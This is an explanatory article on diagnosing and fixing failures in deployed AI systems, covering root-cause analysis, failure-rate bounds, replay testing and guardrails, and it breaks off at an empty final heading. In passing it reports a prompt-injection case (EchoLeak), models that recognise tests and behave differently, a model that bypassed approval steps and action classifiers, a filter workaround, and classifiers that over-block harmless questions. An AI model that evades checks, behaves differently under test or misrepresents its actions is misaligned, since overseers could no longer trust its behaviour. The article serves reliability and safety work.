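# Fixing AI failures: root-cause analysis compared with guardrails, prompt changes and model upgrades

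## What is the difference between containing an AI failure and finding its cause?

The AI systems that companies use to answer customers, write software and carry out tasks online sometimes give wrong answers or take harmful actions. The people who run these systems can respond with containment or root-cause analysis. Containment limits the harm before anyone knows the cause, for example by blocking the bad output or switching the system off. Root-cause analysis looks for the conditions that, if changed, would have prevented the failure and would prevent others like it. Engineers and accident investigators drew this distinction long before AI, in fields such as car manufacturing and aviation.

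Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities computed from the text so far. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and can change its inner workings. The deployer is the one that runs a product on the model, often without access to those workings. An airline or a shop with a support chatbot is usually a deployer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites Air Canada, whose chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

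Such an error can have many causes, as a simpler, invented case shows. Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot sometimes tells customers the limit is 60 days.

### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed system contains much more than its model. Pan and colleagues describe a combination of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part seems to break. An investigator therefore needs a list of the parts, which the table gives in order, from training to the machines that run the finished product, with a possible cause of the wrong refund answer at each.

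| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How it could produce the wrong refund answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward signals | The text a model learns from, and the scores that tell it in training which outputs to produce more often | Developer | People who rated answers preferred confident ones to "I don't know" |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets | Developer; a deployer only if it has an open model or a service for further training | Further training on old support chats made "60 days" the likelier answer |
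| System prompt | Standing instructions given to the model before the user's input | Deployer, in its own product | A line tells the model to take the customer's side when documents conflict |
| Retrieval and tools | Software that fetches documents or looks up orders | Deployer | The search returns last year's policy page |
| Guardrails | Checks outside the model that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and can block or alter them | Both, each for its own checks | The check looks for abuse and never compares answers with the policy |
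| Serving infrastructure | The computers and software that run the model for many users at once | Whoever hosts the model | The server cuts off long inputs, and the policy text is lost |

Engineers call the software around a model (prompts, memory, tools, retrieval and checks) the harness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two incidents that show why it matters whether the cause of a failure lies in the harness or in the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, which anyone with access to the prompt could undo. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. The suspected causes lay in training, and OpenAI was unsure of them. It wrote that several changes, each of which had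 looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A deployer can observe a failure of this kind but can't correct its cause.

A deployer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines takes over responsibility for the serving infrastructure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by users of three open model families (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen). The underlying causes were the same in all three, which the researchers attribute to the models' shared software ecosystem rather than to any one model's design. User reports include only failures that somebody noticed and filed, so wrong answers that are easy to miss, like the refund error, are probably under-represented.

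### Containment, correction and corrective action

Quality engineers distinguish three responses to a defect. Containment keeps the defect away from customers. Correction fixes a detected defect. Corrective action removes the cause so that the same kind of defect does not return. In the shop, staff might answer all questions about returns themselves (containment), write to the customers who received the wrong answer and honour the 60 days (correction), and then delete last year's policy page from the search index and change the routine for retiring old pages (corrective action).

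The "eight disciplines" method, or 8D, puts containment before the search for causes. Ford described it in a manual in 1987, and it remains common in the car industry. In the version set out in the American Society for Quality's *Eight Disciplines 8D*, a team plans the work, assembles people who know the product and describes the problem in measurable terms. It then puts interim containment in place at step D3 and looks for causes at D4. At D4 the team must establish why the problem occurred and why nobody noticed it at the time, and it must verify each cause instead of settling on one by brainstorming. At D5 and D6 it chooses a permanent correction, confirms with numbers that it works, and implements it. At D7 it changes the organisation's procedures to prevent similar problems elsewhere.

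Containment is therefore a legitimate but temporary part of the method. According to Siemens' *8D report*, the team considers removing the containment once the permanent fix is validated, and any defects that still escape mean the team did not identify the causes correctly. The shop could run the same test on a copy of its system by removing the filter that blocks refund answers and checking whether "60 days" comes back.

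Whether a guardrail, prompt change or model upgrade counts as containment or corrective action can vary. A guardrail is usually containment, since it acts on an output that the model has already produced. It can also be part of the corrective action when the missing check explains why the error reached customers unnoticed. Switching to a newer model replaces all the weights, and a rollback returns the system to an earlier version of the model, prompt or harness. Either may remove the cause, but the operator will not know whether it did. All of these can be external interventions, which change what surrounds the model or replace it, and can be made without knowing why it failed.

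A prompt change can repair the cause of a failure or only suppress its symptom. If an investigation finds that a line in the system prompt produces the wrong answer, deleting that line is a cause-level repair, because it changes the condition found to cause the failure. If the wrong answer comes from an old page in the search index, adding "returns close after 30 days" to the prompt is symptom suppression. It makes that wrong answer rarer but leaves the old page in place, and the same index may still supply last year's delivery charges.

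Developers can also change a model's weights without finding the cause of a failure. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, sorts the available fixes by whether they change the weights or only the model's surroundings, and remarks that practitioners rarely connect any of them to a systematic diagnosis. Jeong gives no count to support this remark and describes the proposed scheme of treatments as entirely theoretical. Still, retraining a model until one complaint stops can merely suppress a symptom, just as a filter can.

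### How a root-cause analysis proceeds

Rules on AI have begun to include such investigations. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a root-cause analysis after serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one. Engineering has a fairly settled general method for root-cause analysis.

Finding the cause starts with a measurable description of the failure, such as "In 40 of last week's 2,000 conversations about returns, the answer gave 60 days" rather than "The chatbot is wrong about refunds." The investigators then build a timeline from the last period of normal operation to the failure and list everything that changed in between, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or an update to the document index. This depends on records, and Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers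 and deployers log the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact versions in use and any changes.

The next step is to look for candidate causes. In a popular technique, the Five Whys, investigators ask "why?" of each answer in turn. For example, the customer read "60 days" because the model was given last year's policy. The model was given that policy because the search returned the old page, and the search returned the old page because nobody removed it from the index when the policy changed. Another technique is to draw the candidates as branches of a diagram, grouped by kind. The layers in the table above would make natural branches.

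Up to this point the investigators have only hypotheses. They test a hypothesis by changing only one condition and rerunning the same inputs. When the change is to remove a component, the test is called an ablation. If removing the old page eliminates most of the wrong answers, the page was a cause. The team then fixes the condition in the live system, watches for the failure to return, and looks for the same condition elsewhere.

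Missing evidence can stop an investigation before it finds the cause. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make the system reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could identify contributing factors from the public record, including harness software that failed to filter the malicious input, but they could not establish why the model complied or whether Microsoft's patch was adequate. They would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the documentation of the defences before and after the patch.

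### Whether failures have root causes

Many safety researchers reject the phrase "root cause". Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, which grew out of work on patient safety, says that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have many layers of defence, so one fault seldom causes an accident. An accident needs several small faults, each necessary but not sufficient. On this view, singling one out as the root cause reflects a social need to assign blame. Sidney Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, writes that what people call the root cause "is simply the place where you stop looking any further". His example of better practice is the inquiry into a 1989 crash at Dryden, Canada, in which a pilot took off with ice and snow on the wings. The commission declined to name a probable cause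 and issued 191 recommendations, on matters as distant from the cockpit as airline mergers.

*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) explains this by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated because it has a huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart and describe it. It becomes part of a complex system once crews with different languages, habits and levels of fatigue fly it, because outcomes then emerge from interactions and inspecting the parts won't reveal them. The paper draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that an outcome emerges from a network of causal interactions and not from a single factor. It also reports an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006, in which the crew was the sole reported cause in 81% of cases. That figure is evidence of how investigators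 write their conclusions, but it can't show how many of those conclusions were wrong.

Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software outages, raises the same objection. It criticises the Five Whys for treating the past as a single chain of events, each causing the next, and adds that people who work through an outage often misremember the order of events.

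Much of this is right, but it is an argument against the word "root" more than against the investigation. If several conditions were each necessary, changing any one of them would have prevented the accident, and an investigator can test that. Suppose the shop's error needs both the old policy page and the prompt line that favours the customer when documents conflict. The wrong answer appears in 2% of conversations about returns. Removing only the page reduces that to 0.2%, and removing only the prompt line reduces it to 0.5%. Both are causes, and the shop doesn't need to call either one the root cause. It can repair both, or begin with the page because it may explain other errors as well. The 8D method already allows for this, since its users are meant to identify all applicable causes. Ezell and colleagues also allow for it. They trace an incident through the system's design, its circumstances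 and the agent's own errors, and point out that different parties can act on different factors.

Testing one condition at a time can miss a cause. If two outdated pages in the index contain the same wrong figure, deleting either may change nothing, because the other still supplies it. Similarly, in the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, changes that looked harmless separately may have done damage together. Investigators who find no effect from single changes need to try combinations.

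Cook also argues that an identical accident is very unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing, and that remedies aimed at the last event before an accident make the system more complicated, which adds new ways to fail. He offers no measurements for this, and his argument fits rare catastrophes better than chatbots, because a support system may hold thousands of similar conversations a week and the same error does come back. Engineers can also copy the software, remove a part and run it again, which crash investigators cannot do with a flight. Cook's doubts are more convincing for an unusual incident involving an AI agent on the live internet, where websites and other people's actions were part of the cause. His warning about added complexity also applies to any operator who responds to each new failure by adding another filter.

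### Why language models strain the method

When a conventional program fails, an engineer can normally reproduce the failure by running it again with the same input. This often does not work with language models. Most products choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get "30 days" in the morning and "60 days" in the afternoon. Operators can turn off this randomness with a setting called temperature 0, but the answers may still differ.

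Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab of why identical requests can produce different answers. Servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly affects the sum because computers round. When two continuations are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post that recounts the company's experiment, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After the company changed the calculation so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible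 RL Training* (2025) reports that this kind of fix slows its own serving software by about 34% on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab had reported.

Repeatable output helps an investigator, but a perfectly repeatable system can still fail on only some inputs. Customers phrase the refund question in countless ways, and the system can answer one wording correctly every time and another wrongly every time. The useful measure is therefore the failure rate, which is the share of uses, over a stated range of inputs, in which the system does the unwanted thing. A chatbot that errs in 2% of conversations has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of passing ten independent tests. An engineer who tries the question ten times after a fix and sees no error therefore has almost no evidence that the fix worked, and needs statistics to show that it did.

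A rate also needs a denominator. Pan and colleagues show this with data on 479 occasions when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. For a chatbot or an agent, the denominator could be conversations, hours of work or tool calls, but incident reports seldom record these.

It is therefore more useful to ask why the failure rate changed than why a single failure occurred. There may be no better explanation for one customer getting "60 days" on Tuesday than that an unlikely continuation came up. But a rise in the rate from 0.2% to 2% after an update does have an explanation, and a condition counts as a cause if changing it changes the rate.

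The chain of questions can also end too soon, at "the model produced this" or "the model hallucinated". Dekker describes the same problem in aviation, where reports blame accidents on "loss of situation awareness", which renames the error without explaining it. For example, when pilots forget to arm the spoilers, the panels that help to brake an aircraft on landing, the label "human error" leaves out why the step is easy to miss. Pilots must wait for the landing gear to lock before they arm the spoilers. On some older aircraft the gear can take up to half a minute, and by then the pilots are busy with other landing tasks. Many aircraft also give no warning that the step is missing.

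The cause behind the label is harder to find with a language model. Pan and colleagues point out that older expert systems ran on explicit rules that an engineer could read. A language model has only its weights, and the reasoning that many models write out does not always reflect how they arrived at the answer. Investigators can still change what the model receives, layer by layer, and measure whether the failure rate changes, or they can look for the cause in training and inside the weights. The shop can do the first by itself. If the rate stays at 2% whatever the shop changes in its own prompt, documents and tools, the remaining possible causes are mostly under the developer's or the host's control, and the shop can only contain the failure until one of them acts.

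## What would show that a failure will not come back?

Suppose the shop deletes last year's policy page, and for a week no customer reads "60 days". The shop could offer three kinds of assurance that the error will not come back, each based on different assumptions. An enforced invariant is a rule in the software that makes an action impossible through a particular channel. A statistical bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from test results. A causal explanation identifies the condition that produced the failure and shows that it no longer exists.

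### Invariants, bounds and explanations

The shop could program its payment software to reject any refund on an order older than 30 days. The chatbot then couldn't pay a late refund, even in conversations that nobody tested, because the check doesn't depend on what the model writes. This assumes that the check works, that every refund the chatbot makes passes through it, and that the chatbot can't change it. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend sending an agent's tool calls and outgoing messages through an independent check that the agent can't disable or alter. A check on payments alone doesn't control what the chatbot writes, so it can still tell a customer "60 days", and an employee who reads the chat may pay the refund by hand.

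A rule that stops the chatbot from ever stating the wrong limit is much harder to write, since the chatbot could also express "60 days" as "two months" or "until the end of March". The shop can instead measure how often the error occurs and claim, for example, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers about returns give the wrong limit. The shop can establish this statistical bound without knowing why the system failed. The bound assumes that the test questions resemble what customers will ask, that the trials are independent, and that the grader notices wrong answers. It also applies only to the system that the shop tested. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after a change to the prompt, model or tools.

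A causal explanation can support predictions about inputs that nobody tested. If the old page supplied the wrong figure and the page is gone, the shop has reason to expect correct answers to questions it never tried. This assumes that the page was the cause, that nothing else produces the same wrong answer, and that the page stays gone. Restoring the old index from a backup would bring the error back. The shop can test the explanation by putting the page back in a copy of the system and checking whether the wrong answers return. It still needs to measure the failure rate to find out whether other causes remain.

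### The rule of three

When a test run finds no failures, a formula called the rule of three gives the bound. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

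p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be below 5%. When all n tests pass, statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses. A product with a million uses a day could have a rate of 0.1% and fail 1,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, its operator would need three million clean trials.

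If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, a useless fix has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. The shop's fix is easier to test because the failure rate was 2%. At that rate, a useless fix would have only about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of passing 150 trials, so about 150 clean trials are enough to show that the rate has fallen, although they can't show that it is close to zero.

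Drug researchers have long used the same formula. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. A trial in which no patient suffers a given side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

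Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how many runs it can take to prove that a fix for a rare failure worked. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret tokens. A plain comparison can leak information through its running time, so the safe way takes the same time whatever the tokens are. They then trained the model further on safe examples. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures. Both therefore had the same upper bound on their failure rate, 0.15%, and it was impossible to tell from these runs whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had.

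Their alternative, which takes less computation, is to reverse the effect of the training mathematically and keep going in the same direction until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to estimate the rate in the real model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a directly measured reference value. The method requires the probabilities that the versions before and after training assign to every possible next piece of text. Developers have these, and so does anyone with both versions of an open model, but a deployer that rents a closed model usually does not.

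### Comparing the system with and without the fix

If the shop compares errors in the week before the fix with errors in the week after, it may be measuring a change in what customers asked about, since the number of questions about late returns varies from week to week. Paired replay avoids this problem by running the same recorded conversations through the system with and without the fix, keeping everything else the same.

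Suppose the shop replays 2,000 conversations about returns. The old version gives the wrong limit in 40 of them and the new one in 5. Both versions fail in 3 conversations, which don't help to compare them. Only the old version fails in 37, and only the new one fails in 2. If the fix had no effect, each version would be equally likely to be the one that failed in any of these 39 conversations, and a split as uneven as 37 to 2 would be almost impossible. The 2 new errors may be negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Answers vary from run to run, so the shop would need to repeat those 2 conversations several times to find out.

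Before releasing a model, developers can replay past conversations with it to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count the unwanted answers. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right.

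Replay was less impressive at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

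To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real failure rate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked. A deployer can run the same check on a smaller scale. If the shop's unfixed system fails in 2% of live conversations but only 0.5% of replayed ones, the replay is missing something, perhaps the customer's order history. The shop should correct that before it trusts any comparison.

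Replaying an agent is harder because its tools act on files and websites that have since changed, and a rerun could do damage. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, an automated judge that compared simulated runs with real ones was fooled 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a record of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

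Replay covers only situations that have already occurred, so the shop also needs held-out variants, which are new versions of the failing case that the team sets aside before it designs the fix. If the original question was "Can I return shoes after 45 days?", the variants might involve a gift, be in another language or mention the return period halfway through a complaint. A fix that works only on the original question has not removed the general problem. If the team keeps adjusting the fix until every variant passes, the variants are no longer a reliable test, because the fix may be fitted to them too.

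Regression tests rerun tasks that the old system handled well, to check whether a fix has side effects. For example, if the shop sells mattresses with a real 60-day trial, a fix that makes the chatbot avoid the phrase "60 days" would break its answers about that trial.

### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three gives a wrong result if its assumptions are wrong. One common problem is that real users differ from the test set. OpenAI tried its replay method with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations that people had agreed to share, generating new answers to about 100,000 of them with each of five models. It suspected in advance that the collection would under-represent sensitive uses and newer habits. On average, rates estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI's own product. An error of that size may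 be acceptable when choosing between two models, but it could mean that a claimed limit of 0.1% should be more than 0.2%.

Repeated trials can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the shop asks 100 different questions 30 times each and sees no failures in the 3,000 answers. If the failure depends mainly on how the customer phrases the question, the shop has tested little more than 100 cases, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The prompt stress-testing paper accounts for this by resampling whole prompts, rather than single answers, when it calculates its margins of error.

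The person or program that grades the answers may miss failures. If a grader catches only half of them, 3,000 trials without a detected failure give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. More generally, the bound becomes 3/(n × s), where s is the share of failures that the grader catches. The shop can estimate s by adding known wrong answers to the test and counting how many the grader flags. If the grader never catches some kind of failure, running more trials won't reveal it.

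Graders and monitoring systems miss failures in practice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 19 of them (53%) set off no alert. People discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of the evaluation system itself.

These figures are only a rough guide. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, although a second person classified 20 of them by type and agreed every time. The sample favours severe cases that reached courts or regulators, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not an AI system in the usual sense. The 5 evaluation failures count as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent, still too many for an operator to treat the absence of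 alerts as evidence that a fix worked.

### Models that can recognise a test

Many AI models can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. A low failure rate in testing may therefore be weak evidence of the rate in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three company families compared, the newest model scored highest. The experiment asked the models to make this judgment, so it can't show how often they would make it unprompted or whether it would change their behavior.

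Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for signs that its Claude models recognized they were being tested, using a method that translates a model's internal numbers into readable text. It found such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions such as deleting important files, and under 1% of the time in real conversations. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it might be in a test, so an operator searching the transcripts for such remarks would have found none. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details.

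More trials do not solve this problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single average score can't reveal a gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. In one of the paper's invented examples, one model does something in every test-like situation and never in ordinary use, while another does it half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of both situations, the rate is 50% for each model, so only separate figures would distinguish them. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If the test setting lowers scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

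The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which the effects of altering test awareness varied in size and direction between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers.

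How much this matters depends on the failure. The shop's chatbot gave the wrong limit because it read an old page, and it would probably do so whether or not the question looked like a test. The risk is greater with deception or destructive actions, where training may have taught a model to behave well in situations that resemble tests. Realistic inputs help in those cases. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. But OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it still relies on tests designed to provoke them, and these tests can't measure how often the failures will occur in ordinary use.

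## What can a guardrail guarantee?

The shop could add a guardrail on the day a customer reports the wrong return limit, before anyone has found the old policy page. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that guardrails are popular partly because teams can add or update them without retraining the model, and can use the same filters in many products. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market, and argue that companies rely on such filters too much. How much a guardrail can guarantee depends mostly on how it reaches its decisions.

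### How the main kinds work

A deterministic validator applies a fixed rule, written in ordinary code, and always gives the same result for the same text. The simplest is a list of banned words. A more useful one for the shop would search each answer for a number followed by "days", compare it with the return period in the current policy file, and hold the answer back if the two differ. This validator catches every "60 days" and takes almost no time to run. But it misses "two months", and it blocks the true statement that customers can try a mattress for 60 days. Validators work better on structured output, such as an order number that must exist in the database, because the format limits what the model can write.

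Burt and colleagues give examples of harm that contains no banned word, such as plausible but inaccurate medical advice, or worse treatment of a legally protected group. Operators use classifiers to catch more of these cases. A classifier is a model that reads a request, an answer or both and scores how likely the text is to belong to an unwanted category. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, the system blocks the answer, replaces it or passes the request to another model. A classifier can learn that "two months" and "60 days" make the same claim, but it can also miss failures and block good answers. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also blocks more good answers.

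Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company chose its thresholds for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look somewhat safer than they are, but it also means more refusals for ordinary users.

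A permission check stands between an agent and its tools. The agent can't move money itself. It writes a request, such as "refund order 4417, 80 euros". Before the harness carries out the request, the permission check looks up the order and the customer and compares them with a set of rules. It then allows the refund, refuses it or refers it to an employee. After a refusal, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

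### Why a permission check can enforce a rule

The shop's payment check enforces an invariant because it allows only refunds on orders up to 30 days old, and the payment channel sends only payments that the check allows. The invariant would hold even with a much worse model.

The operator of a classifier that reads free text can claim only a statistical bound on its error rate, because the classifier's verdicts are predictions learned from examples, and some will be wrong.

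The invariant also depends on where the check gets its data. The check should read the order date from the order database, because if it relies on the date in the agent's request, a wrong date can get an ineligible refund approved. Other routes to the same result need checks too, since an agent that can't refund an order past the refund window may still be able to send the customer a gift voucher.

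Every route is harder to cover when a tool is more general. A refund tool accepts an order number and an amount, and a few rules can cover everything it does. A command line lets an agent delete the same file with many different commands, so a list of forbidden commands has the same weakness as a list of banned words. The operator can get a stronger guarantee by limiting which files and network addresses the agent's account can reach, whatever command the agent writes.

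An agent may also find a way around a check. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced an updated model in September 2026, reports that in testing the model could still sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers that screen its actions in automatic mode.

Even a check that meets all these conditions guarantees only that its own rule is followed. The agent can still refund the wrong item within 30 days, or turn away a customer who is entitled to a refund.

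### What a detection rate means in practice

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them. Its operator adds a classifier that detects 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

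The filter reduces the failures that reach users from 1,000 a day to 50. It also blocks 9,990 good answers, so only 950 of its 10,940 blocks, about 9%, are correct. Good answers outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so 1% of the good answers is more than 95% of the failures. If the service failed in 2% of requests, like the shop's chatbot, about 66% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. A filter therefore blocks more good answers for each failure it catches when failures are rarer.

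The operator might add a second filter that also misses 5% of failures. If the two filters' misses are independent, the second one misses 5% of the remaining 50, and 2.5 failures a day get through. But failures that one filter misses are often hard for another to catch. If the second filter misses half of the 50, 25 a day get through, ten times as many.

Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal this difference, because the second filter misses 5% of all failures in both cases. The operator has to run both filters on the same known failures and count the ones that both miss. The second filter also adds false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the good answers that passed the first, another 9,890 users a day lose theirs.

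The filters can also run in sequence, with the second checking only what the first flags and the system blocking only what both flag. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 9,990 to about 100 a day and about 90% of blocks are correct, but 97.5 failures get through instead of 50. The operator can catch some of these by making the first filter more sensitive, because a false alarm there only triggers the second check.

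Anthropic uses a two-stage design of this kind. A probe that needs little computation reads the model's internal numbers on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic says this takes about 1% extra computation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on this system, the previous version needed 23% extra computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. Anthropic reported that in automated tests, the previous version blocked over 95% of advanced attempts to get round the model's safety training, up from 14% without it.

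### Filters that share blind spots

Two filters are likely to miss the same failures if they are built on the same model, were trained on the same examples or receive the same incomplete information. At the shop, two classifiers that compare answers with the retrieved documents would both accept "60 days", because last year's policy page supports it. A third such classifier wouldn't help, but a validator that checks answers against the current policy file would, because it doesn't rely on the retrieved documents.

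A recent monitoring method raises the question of shared blind spots. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

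These are the most recent detection figures that Anthropic has published for a system in production, but they measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed would not lower the 78%. In the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a prompt that has misled the model once may also mislead it when it reviews the exchange. Small separate classifiers capture less of the context, but they are isolated from whatever misled the main model. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't bypass.

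Zhang and colleagues report, however, that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so its blind spots must differ at least partly from theirs. How far they overlap is unknown. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* points out that the method flags conversations for later review and blocks nothing, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't prevent a user from getting an answer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags, which is one reason to rank flags by priority.

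### How often production filters block harmless requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of just refusing them. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes correctly flagged requests, so it is an upper limit on wrongly interrupted sessions, not a false-alarm rate.

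Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a false alarm from launch week, when the question "What is protein?" was passed to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still triggered them.

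Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model. A filter that allows more will interrupt less often even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 60% figure is also relative to an earlier, very strict filter, so it doesn't give the share of harmless requests that the newer filters still block.

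An update can also make false alarms more common. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's filters in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Determined testers still get past published filters, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

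### Repairing a blocked answer

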